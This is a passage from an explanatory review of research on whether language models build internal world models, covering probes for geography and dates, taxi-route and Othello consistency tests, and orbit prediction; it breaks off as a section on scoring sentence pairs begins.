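Word averages therefore account for at least half of the variation in where the places are. To see how, Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names at each edge of the map. For eastern places, he found British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". For western places, he found American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and for southern places, "mozambican" and "dengue". A probe can combine hundreds of such clues into a rough location, even though none of the words gives a coordinate.

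Averages of word vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, while a language model may be able to identify which one a longer name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for every Wikipedia article. Training computes each vector from the words around links to that article and from the articles linked with it, so the vector for Paris in Texas reflects only how people write about that town.

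This table covers the 89% of listed places and 63% of listed people that have such a vector. To produce it, Barenholtz probed Llama-2-7B and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. His Llama-2 results on the full lists closely matched the published ones.

| Source of the numbers | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error for places (km) | Year of death, R² | Median error for deaths (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
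| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For historical figures, the article vectors are almost as good as Llama-2. For places, they close most of the gap in R², but their median error is 2,448 km, more than three times Llama-2's 758 km, which is roughly the distance from London to Zurich.

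Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia on places, which is true of R², but their typical error is twice as large. The two measures can disagree because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions count heavily. The squares of four 20-degree errors add up to 1,600. Three errors of 5 degrees and one of 39 give nearly the same total, 1,596, although three of the four predictions are much better. Pythia's errors seem more like the second set. Even a fairly small language model therefore has a clear advantage in resolution over the best static vectors.

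### The right country, but where in it?

Barenholtz also tested the country-membership explanation directly, using a predictor that was given each place's true country and predicted the average coordinates of the training places in that country. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B. A similar predictor, given only the century in which each person died, had an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

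So on these lists, a probe can get an almost perfect R² without any detail below the level of the country or century. The probe on Llama-2-7B scores lower than perfect country labels would. Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removed all predicted differences within countries, and R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

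To measure those differences separately, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. In the invented example, a probe that predicts only country centres would score 0, and the probe that places the countries too close together would score 1.

| Source of the numbers | Within countries, latitude | Within countries, longitude | Within centuries |
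|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Llama-2 is clearly better than GloVe at predicting latitude within countries, but it is still poor. Its correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation. The timeline is even coarser. The probe can usually distinguish a medieval king from a Victorian novelist, but it is little better than chance at predicting which of two Victorians died first.

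However, these correlations understate what the activations contain. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country label. The probe's overall R² fell to about 0.01, as expected under the country-membership explanation. But within countries, a new probe's correlations were higher than before, at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. An ordinary probe probably fits local detail less well because it also has to fit the large differences between countries.

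The model therefore represents more than a list of countries. Static vectors contain some of this local information too, and when Barenholtz removed the part they shared with the model, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the local order remained, and a linear formula could not recover that part from these static vectors. It could still come from labels for smaller regions, such as Bavaria or Andalusia.

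At some point, the difference between labels and a map becomes hard to draw. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves suspect that the model represents a place by combining nearby reference points at several scales, such as a continent, a country and a region, and that larger models add more points and finer scales. Such a system would be a map of sorts if the reference points were arranged correctly in relation to each other. If they were only separate labels, all the geometry would come from the probe. (People's mental maps also depend partly on regions, and have distortions as a result.)

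### Leaving out a continent

If the arrangement comes from the model, a probe should be able to extend it to areas it wasn't trained on. Removing one country is a fairly mild test, because the probe is still trained on the country's neighbours. Barenholtz removed whole continents, and the probe failed with every set of numbers he tried. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than always guessing the average position.

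| Continent left out | Median error in latitude (degrees) | Median error in longitude (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random test places) | 3 | 8 |
| Africa | 20 | 17 |
| Americas | 27 | 153 |
| Asia | 7 | 70 |
| Europe | 34 | 24 |
| Oceania | 54 | 148 |

An error of 34 degrees of latitude would move Paris as far south as Dakar. The longitude errors for the Americas are even larger, about the difference between New York and Delhi.

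Longitude is a partly unfair test because, without the Americas, the training data include very few places far to the west, so the probe has to predict values well outside the range it learned from. But if the model had one direction in its activations for west and another for north, as the simplest idea of a linear map suggests, a probe that found those directions should still have got the Americas roughly right. The probes evidently relied on clues that work on some continents and not on others. A general direction might still exist, because a probe is trained only to reduce its error on the training places and may not use that direction if local clues do better.

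The timeline has the same weakness, although the language models did somewhat better than the static vectors here. When Barenholtz removed one of five periods at a time from the probe's training data, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for all the static vectors. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for the earliest period, which ended in 1150, and 337 years for the latest, which began in 1815. For the periods in between, where the probe had training examples on both sides, the median error was between 97 and 133 years.

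Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit with a different method. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They subtracted the numbers for late texts from those for early ones to get a time axis, then ranked other texts by their position along it. On newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, this worked well for dates between those of the examples that defined the axis, but not reliably for earlier or later dates. They conclude that the axis reflects how news topics changed over that period, rather than representing time in general.

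A map should also get distances right. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, compared the distances between countries on the globe with the distances between them in the activations of small language models, without using a probe. For each country, they ranked the other countries by both distances and checked how well the rankings matched. The average rank correlation was about 0.2. This means that if Spain is closer than Poland to France in the activations, for instance, a comparison like this would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Activations also encode much else about a country, such as its language and wealth, so a few of the dimensions could still contain a better map. But the low correlation is direct evidence about consistency, which R² doesn't measure, and it suggests that consistency is weak.

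### How far the static baseline reaches

The comparison with static vectors most weakens the argument that language models must have built an internal model of the world because a linear probe can read coordinates and dates from their activations. A linear probe can also read these from static vectors, though less accurately, and it works even for places it hasn't seen. Barenholtz found that most of what the probe reads from Llama-2 overlaps with what it can read from static vectors. When he removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from static vectors, R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

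Barenholtz argues that this kind of evidence cannot distinguish a world model from information about which words occur together. He does not claim that language models lack world models. His comparisons cannot fully determine whether Llama-2's advantage comes from a better record of word associations or from something of a different kind. He describes the article vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the score once someone supplies the right article, whereas Llama-2 has to identify the place from its name alone. The article vectors have another advantage because they and many of the test names come from Wikipedia.

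Information can still be geography even if static vectors contain it. Text contains clues to location because places near each other share languages, weather and governments. If a model combined enough of these clues to put towns in the right order along a coast, the result would be a map. But current results are mostly about which country a place belongs to. A better test, as Barenholtz suggests, would use places whose names point to the wrong location. Moscow, Idaho, would be an example, because a model that relied on the words that usually appear near "Moscow" would put it in Russia.

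The largest model Barenholtz tested has 7 billion weights, and Gurnee and Tegmark's results improve steadily up to 70 billion. A larger model might have much better order within countries, or cope with a missing continent. His results don't show whether it would, and he recommends running the same comparison on larger models.

He also says that the comparison has no bearing on causal evidence. Static vectors don't produce text, so they cannot show whether a language model uses the location that a probe reads. A model could rely on its coordinates to answer a question even if a word vector contained the same coordinates.

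### Does the model use its map?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights closely matched the directions their probes had found. They found several whose activity tracked the location or date of what a name referred to. These neurons formed without human labels, so the probe's training can't have created them.

They then intervened on one time neuron in Llama-2-7B, whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and creator followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron at a series of fixed values. For one song, one film and one book, the predicted decade changed with the neuron's value. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the dates the model writes, but three titles are a small sample.

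The evidence for space neurons is harder to interpret. The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and listed the contexts where the model's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, many of the contexts required the name of a region, such as a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". For another, all ten contexts were about climate, and most required a code from the Köppen climate system. That neuron may represent how hot or wet a place is. It would still correlate with location, because the tropics are warm, but the model would be using it to describe climate.

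Chen and colleagues tested the whole set of coordinates at once. They gave GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-weight model, sentences ending in "is located in the country of" and changed the activations at the place's name in small steps. Each step moved the probe's reading closer to the true coordinates in one version and further from them in the other.

| Edit to the activations | Change in correct answers | Change in correct answers among the top five |
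|---|---|---|
| Closer to the true coordinates | +0.18 points | +0.35 points |
| Further from the true coordinates | −49.6 points | −69.8 points |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the first edit helped so little because the model was already doing about as well as it could. The collapse after the second edit is evidence that the model needs the coordinates, but the edit may also have damaged the activations more generally. It moved them 80 steps away from the right answer, toward no particular alternative, and may have left them in a state that the later layers had never encountered. Almost any task would then have suffered. Random changes had no effect in a related experiment, which is some evidence against this explanation, but that experiment used a separate classifier to read the country from the last layer, not the model's own next word.

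In a more informative edit, the researchers moved the activations for Tokyo towards a chosen location, the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. The scores for neighbouring countries also changed in the expected direction, which would be odd if the coordinates were irrelevant. But the classifier's answer was still Japan. The edit apparently left other information intact, probably including a direct association between Tokyo and Japan.

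*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats the experiment as an example of the right kind of test for whether a model's activations can represent the world by sharing its structure. Chen and colleagues made the match between the activations and the world better or worse, then measured performance. The paper also notes that they examined only the match with real geography, and that both of their models were trained only to predict text, without human feedback.

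Edits have worked better when the text describes where things are. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports three directions in the activations of Llama-3.2-3B for the positions of objects in a described scene. Pushing the activations along one direction made the model say that one object was above another in 100 out of 100 cases. Such a scene is closer to the Othello board than to a map of the world, because the model has just read all the information it needs. Unlike with Tokyo and Japan, it has no competing facts to fall back on.

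### Newer models and finer maps

The most extensive probing of places is still on Llama-2, a 2023 model. Studies of newer models suggest that the map is easy to find but still coarse. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an R² of 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude on held-out cities in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. These scores are only slightly above those of the best word averages on Gurnee and Tegmark's list, though the comparison is rough because the cities differ.

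Feuerstein and colleagues addressed the country-label problem differently, by placing famous sites around the world using only two pairs of examples to define each axis. The positions had a correlation of 0.80 with true latitude and 0.94 with true longitude. Two pairs are far too few to memorise where each country is, so this large-scale arrangement must already be in the embeddings. At least on the scale of continents, that is better evidence against pure country labels than a high R² from a probe with thousands of weights. It doesn't rule out word associations, since static vectors might do well on the same test. The Statue of Liberty, for example, ended up far from New York, and Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that its many replicas or the common words "statue" and "liberty" may explain the error.

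They also looked at how a straight axis misrepresents longitude. Longitude runs in a circle, so 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are close together on the globe but at opposite ends of a line. When the researchers divided the world into three sections, the order of cities from Tokyo eastwards to Manhattan, across the date line, had a correlation of 0.93 with the true order. They think the embeddings may represent longitude as a circle, but have yet to test this with a circular axis. Chen and colleagues had earlier trained a probe to minimise distances on a sphere, and it produced a more recognisable world map than a probe that treated degrees as ordinary numbers.

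Very little of this detail seems to extend to locations within cities. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent open models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-4-12B) the coordinates of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London and asked them to describe the surroundings. Before any further training, the descriptions from gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 did worse than one picked at random from other listings in the same city, and Gemma-4's did only slightly better.

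That result is less bad than it sounds, partly because the score measures how closely a description resembles what the host wrote, and even a random listing has the style of an Airbnb advertisement. Starting from coordinates is also harder than starting from a name, because a model may have learned a good deal about Venice Beach without connecting it to its coordinates. Still, a model with a usable map of Los Angeles should be able to identify what is at a given position.

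Chu and colleagues then trained the models on some parts of each city and tested them on others. When the models received coordinates as text, they were best at reproducing descriptions of locations from their training data, where an exact coordinate works much like a name. In parts of the city they had not seen, they did better when the researchers replaced the digits with a continuous encoding, in which nearby positions have similar numbers. As digits, 33.99 and 34.01 look quite different, although the points are only about 2 km apart, so a model that reads coordinates as text has to learn that they are close.

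Even when models encode spatial information, they may not use it consistently. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested models on spatial reasoning tasks and decoded the relevant positions with an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers shifted the answers in the expected direction, but the spatial information didn't persist and varied with the wording and format of the task. The paper describes the spatial representations as "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated into decision-making".

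## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction from an inconsistent model

The probes on Llama-2 were a poor test of consistency. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it more directly, by training networks on routes through Manhattan and comparing their predictions with one another. The networks almost always chose a legal next turn, but the streets implied by their routes did not form a possible map. A related study of planetary orbits found that a network could predict where a planet would go next without learning anything like the law of gravity. Other researchers have since disputed what both results mean. For the taxi result, they did so by examining the internal workings of the same kind of network.

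### Three kinds of route

The taxi networks learned from lists such as "origin, destination, N, NW, E, end". They received no coordinates or street names, and nothing told them which intersections a taxi passed on the way. The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and Vafa and colleagues used it to generate three sets of training routes:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
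- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes that were shortest after a program had lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that took random legal turns from a random starting point.

The shortest-path network had 89 million weights, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The shortest-path network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

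### Same state, same continuations

A street map is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states in which the current state and the next input determine the next state. A taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination. If it turns east at a given corner, it can end up in only one place, however it got to that corner.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest such automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations. Researchers can therefore test a network for a consistent map by comparing the continuations it allows after different routes, without examining its activations.

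A test for a world model has to compare more than the next move. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the discs, makes a legal move whenever no column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its move would be legal in more than 99% of positions.

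### The two tests on a small map

An invented map with six intersections shows how the tests work. Intersections 1, 2 and 3 run from west to east, and 4, 5 and 6 lie directly north of them. Traffic can go only east (E) or north (N), and every ride starts at 1. Suppose a network makes two mistakes. After the route N, E, which leads to 5, it doesn't allow the move east to 6. After the route N, which leads to 4, it allows another move north, where there is no street.

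The compression test compares routes to the same intersection. The routes E, N and N, E both lead to intersection 5, but the network allows a move east only after E, N, so intersection 5 scores 0. The only other intersection with several routes is 6, which scores 1 because the network correctly allows no further moves there. The average, 0.5, is the network's compression precision.

The distinction test compares routes to different intersections. A taxi at 1 and a taxi at 2 can both go either east or north, so their next moves cannot tell them apart. Longer continuations can:

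| Continuation | Possible from 1 | Possible from 2 | Network allows from 1 | Network allows from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, E | yes | no | yes | no |
| E, N, E | yes | no | yes | no |
| N, E, E | yes | no | no | no |
| N, N | no | no | yes | no |

Three continuations actually separate the two intersections. The network's list includes two of them, so its distinction recall is 2/3. The list also has a third entry, N, N, which depends on a street that doesn't exist, so the network's distinction precision is also 2/3.

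In general, for routes $s_1$ and $s_2$ to the states $q_1$ and $q_2$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

$L(q)$ is the set of continuations that are possible from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ is the set that the network allows after route $s$. The backslash means "but not". $B$ contains the shortest continuations that are possible from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B_m$ is the corresponding set for the network.

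A real network gives every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed only if every move in it has a probability above 1%. For the compression test, they sample 30 continuations after one route in a pair and check them after the other. The pair fails if any move falls below the threshold.

### Good directions, poor consistency

The table compares the usual measures with the new ones. The probe is linear and reads the taxi's current intersection from the last layer.

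| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks score very well on the usual measures. The two trained on efficient routes do badly on all the new measures. The network trained on random walks distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but half the time it fails to treat two routes to the same state alike. Its score for treating such routes alike, called compression, was 100% when only the next move was compared.

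Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, as if the driver had come to a closed road. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table shows the percentage of rides each network completed correctly.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
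| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly 32% of rides. The success rate of the network trained on this data fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that almost any detour made it fail. The random-walk network was much less affected by detours, even when each one replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. With 75% of turns replaced this way, it still completed 51% of rides.

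The researchers collected 6,400 rides from each network to reconstruct the map its routes implied. Their program used a real street wherever one fitted and added a false one only when a ride required it. Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. For comparison, the researchers also built a map from correct rides with random errors added at the network's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the network did not simply have the right map and make occasional errors.

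That comparison rules out only errors in which a single direction changes at random. A taxi driver who mistakes one corner for another would make systematic errors, which could distort a reconstructed map much more.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The same tests give very different results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scores 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the one trained on championship games scores 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the network's moves, the championship version completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, while the random-game version completed 97%. So a network that learned from enough varied games can pass these tests almost perfectly.

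Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles with three people and three seats. "Anna is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" implies the same arrangement as "Anna is in seat 1 and Carl is in seat 3", so a model should accept the same further statements after either one.

| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
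| Llama-3 70B | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but usually gave inconsistent judgements when descriptions were equivalent. Its compression score probably understates how accurate its individual judgements were, because the test used five further statements for each pair of descriptions, and a pair failed if the model's judgements differed on any of them. A model that judged each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 0.21. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for their successors.

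### An accurate map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give the most detailed reply in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They averaged the random-walk network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one pattern per intersection. By matching the network's activations to the closest pattern, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

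They also checked that the network uses these patterns. They took rides one move from the destination and replaced the pattern for the taxi's real intersection with the pattern for an intersection that required a different move. In 200 cases, the network chose the correct move for the new intersection 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the pattern for a random intersection. The streets were almost as easy to recover. For intersections held out of the training data, linear probes predicted with 89.2% accuracy where a legal move would lead.

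Beckmann and colleagues argue that the network makes illegal moves because it loses track of its position. It stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a space of about 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. If the signal for the real intersection weakens, the pattern for another one can become stronger, and the network may then make a move that is legal only there.

This happens most in conditions that were rare in training. The shortest route for a trip in the map reconstruction was typically 32 moves, compared with 9 for a training trip. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 moves from the destination made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the reconstruction test. Of the rides that went off the map, 57.4% did so from such states.

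The same analysis shows that a model can score poorly on compression while still tracking the correct intersection. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes every time, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. When they kept a set of routes fixed and moved only the destination, compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. The farthest trips had continuations of about 85 moves, and each pair was tested on 30 continuations, so roughly 2,550 moves all had to stay above the 1% threshold. A pair can therefore fail on a long trip because of one move below the threshold, far from where the two routes met.

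The scores also depend on the threshold. In checks by Vafa and colleagues, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised the random-walk network's compression score from 0.46 to 0.79, while both distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. Lowering it to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99 but cut distinction recall to 0.11, because almost anything then counted as allowed. No threshold gave perfect scores, but the network looks much more consistent at 0.01% than in the main table.

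Losing track of position is part of the problem, but probably not all of it. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The remaining failures may come from interference that the edit did not remove, or from gaps in the map, where about one street in ten was still unreadable.

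To navigate, the network also uses a signal for the direction of the destination, which is separate from its map. When the researchers erased this signal, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but success on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94% to 23%.

This means much of the random-walk network's coarseness comes from faulty updating rather than inconsistency. Its map is mostly right, but the network sometimes misidentifies its position on the map, mistaking one corner for another. A better map would not correct that error, so the two faults need different remedies.

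### Better routes and other training methods

The defence does not apply to the networks trained on efficient routes, and the original conclusion that their maps are poor still looks right. The intersection patterns were reliable for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the noisy one, and the street probes were right only 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. The original probe had read the position from the shortest-path network with 91% accuracy, so part of this gap depends on the method.

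Random walks help because they reach the same corner by many routes and leave it in every legal direction. Training data made up only of shortest paths contains no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk set was also by far the largest, but size alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, because the noisy routes contained about 14 times as many tokens as the plain shortest paths and produced no better map. This agrees with the Othello results.

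The training objective makes a smaller difference. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks on the random walks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. The best compression score rose to 0.71, and the reconstructed map was closer to the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller improvement in a smaller network, from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained networks to predict several turns at once, which improved compression but slightly lowered distinction precision. Evidently, representing routes to the same place more similarly can also make different places harder to distinguish.

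A smaller network can do better at this task. Both networks had accurate maps, but the one with 384 activations per token stayed on real streets in 96.7% of rides, compared with 91.5% for the one with 1,600. The smaller network also lost its position about a third as often.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with his law of gravity, which also applied to problems that Kepler's laws could not solve. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

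The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. A high R² is weak evidence here, because a planet moves so little between observations that predicting no movement also gets a high R². But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting no movement, so it had learned a great deal about orbits.

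They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the strength of this force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, the network received 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger test, a program searched for the simplest formula that fitted the network's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law on all five samples when it was run on the predictions of a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

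The strange formulas are good evidence that the network did not generalise from one law, but they don't show that it learned those formulas as laws. A search for a formula will return whichever one fits best, even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

The comparison also favours the simple predictor, because a network that sees only positions cannot work out a small planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system. In the test on our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces to the same maximum, so mass made no difference, and the network still did badly.

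### What a network extrapolates from

The force test is one case of a more general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples allow several. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a world model to test, such as the board in Othello.
2. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories.
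3. See how this copy labels new histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, and check whether histories that lead to the same state tend to get the same label, and histories that lead to different states tend to get different ones.

Suppose the route E, N on the small street map has the label 1. A network that generalises from the map should also give 1 to N, E, because both routes end at intersection 5, but one that generalises from the first move might not. No single answer is correct for a new state, so the probe measures the pattern of answers rather than their accuracy.

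For orbits, the labels were numbers calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The probe also gave poor results for networks trained on Othello. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 for separating boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for separating boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it generalises partly from the set of legal moves instead of the full board.

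Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. They consider this grouping useful because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal next turn. The grouping can exist alongside a detailed map, so a bias towards legal moves doesn't show that the board or the map is missing.

Another experiment in the same study had a more favourable result for the Othello model. The researchers trained networks to say whether a board has more black discs or more white ones. The transformer pretrained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that pretraining. Pretraining had clearly taught the network something about the board that it could use in a new task, even though the board was not what it relied on most when it had only 100 examples.

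### Testing general language models on orbits

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the force test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formula search did not recover Newton's law for any of the models.

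The arithmetic is easy for anyone who recognises the problem. In the published prompt, the planet's distance from the sun falls from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's. One known force is then enough to calculate the last one, which should be about 11% larger because $(27.0/25.6)^2$ is about 1.11. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The models' training data certainly covered gravity, so the test mainly measured whether they would apply it to unlabelled numbers. The result is weak evidence about their knowledge of physics, and newer models have replaced all three.

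### Changing how the network sees space and time

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, as with the Airbnb coordinates written as digits. In the trained network, a linear formula recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters.

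Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of space could not calculate distances, let alone forces. That claim is probably too strong. They measured only the embeddings, before any of the network's layers had processed them, and a network that predicts positions so accurately must handle them precisely somewhere.

The network did learn to fit ellipses, however, as Kepler did, when they gave it coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise to its training examples. The noise was meant to keep small errors from building up as the network predicted further ahead. When they also limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force. Over short time steps, a planet's next position depends only on its last two, so the network could predict it without the rest of the orbit, which it would need to fit an ellipse.

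The same basic design can therefore learn either kind of model. But the researchers already knew the form of Newton's law when they chose these limits, and their solar systems had only one planet and a sun of fixed mass, which left less to discover. Their results explain why the original network could predict orbits without using forces. It had a long record of past positions, so it could predict the orbit from its shape.

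### How exact does a model have to be?

*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on the use of these models in economics, cites both studies by Vafa's group and calls the evidence for world models "at best mixed". It warns economists not to treat a model's errors as noise around an accurate picture of the world. Treating errors that way now seems roughly right for the random-walk network, although its errors have a pattern. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes more cautiously that researchers have no agreed standard for world models and that different tests can disagree. For example, networks trained on random Othello games pass the compression test but do poorly on the inductive bias probe.

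The taxi and orbit networks are also small by current standards, and each learned from a single kind of data. A general language model is trained on street directions, descriptions of neighbourhoods and physics textbooks, and may combine them in ways that these networks could not. The results therefore can't show how consistent a large language model's world model of Manhattan is, but they do show that nearly perfect next-step accuracy is not enough to establish that a world model is consistent, whatever the network's size.

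An inconsistent model may still be good enough for its usual task. The shortest-path network works very well for navigating Manhattan when no roads are closed. Perfect recovery is also an unreasonable standard in general because, as Balogh and Jelasity point out, no method can guarantee learning exactly the right set of sequences from examples alone, even for finite automata. Learning to produce only valid sequences, though not necessarily all of them, is possible in principle. A taxi driver who met that standard might not know every street but would never try to turn into one that doesn't exist.

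## Single events: impossible, unlikely and likely

A program can check whether a route through Manhattan follows real streets. There is no comparable set of rules for checking everyday events, and some are unlikely but possible. For example, a laptop cannot buy a teacher, whereas a boy can tutor his nanny, though nannies more often tutor boys. Knowing both facts helps to predict text, and human readers use such knowledge to anticipate the next word. Researchers test whether language models have this knowledge by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to two almost identical sentences.

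### Scoring a pair

The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens in turn. These products are tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

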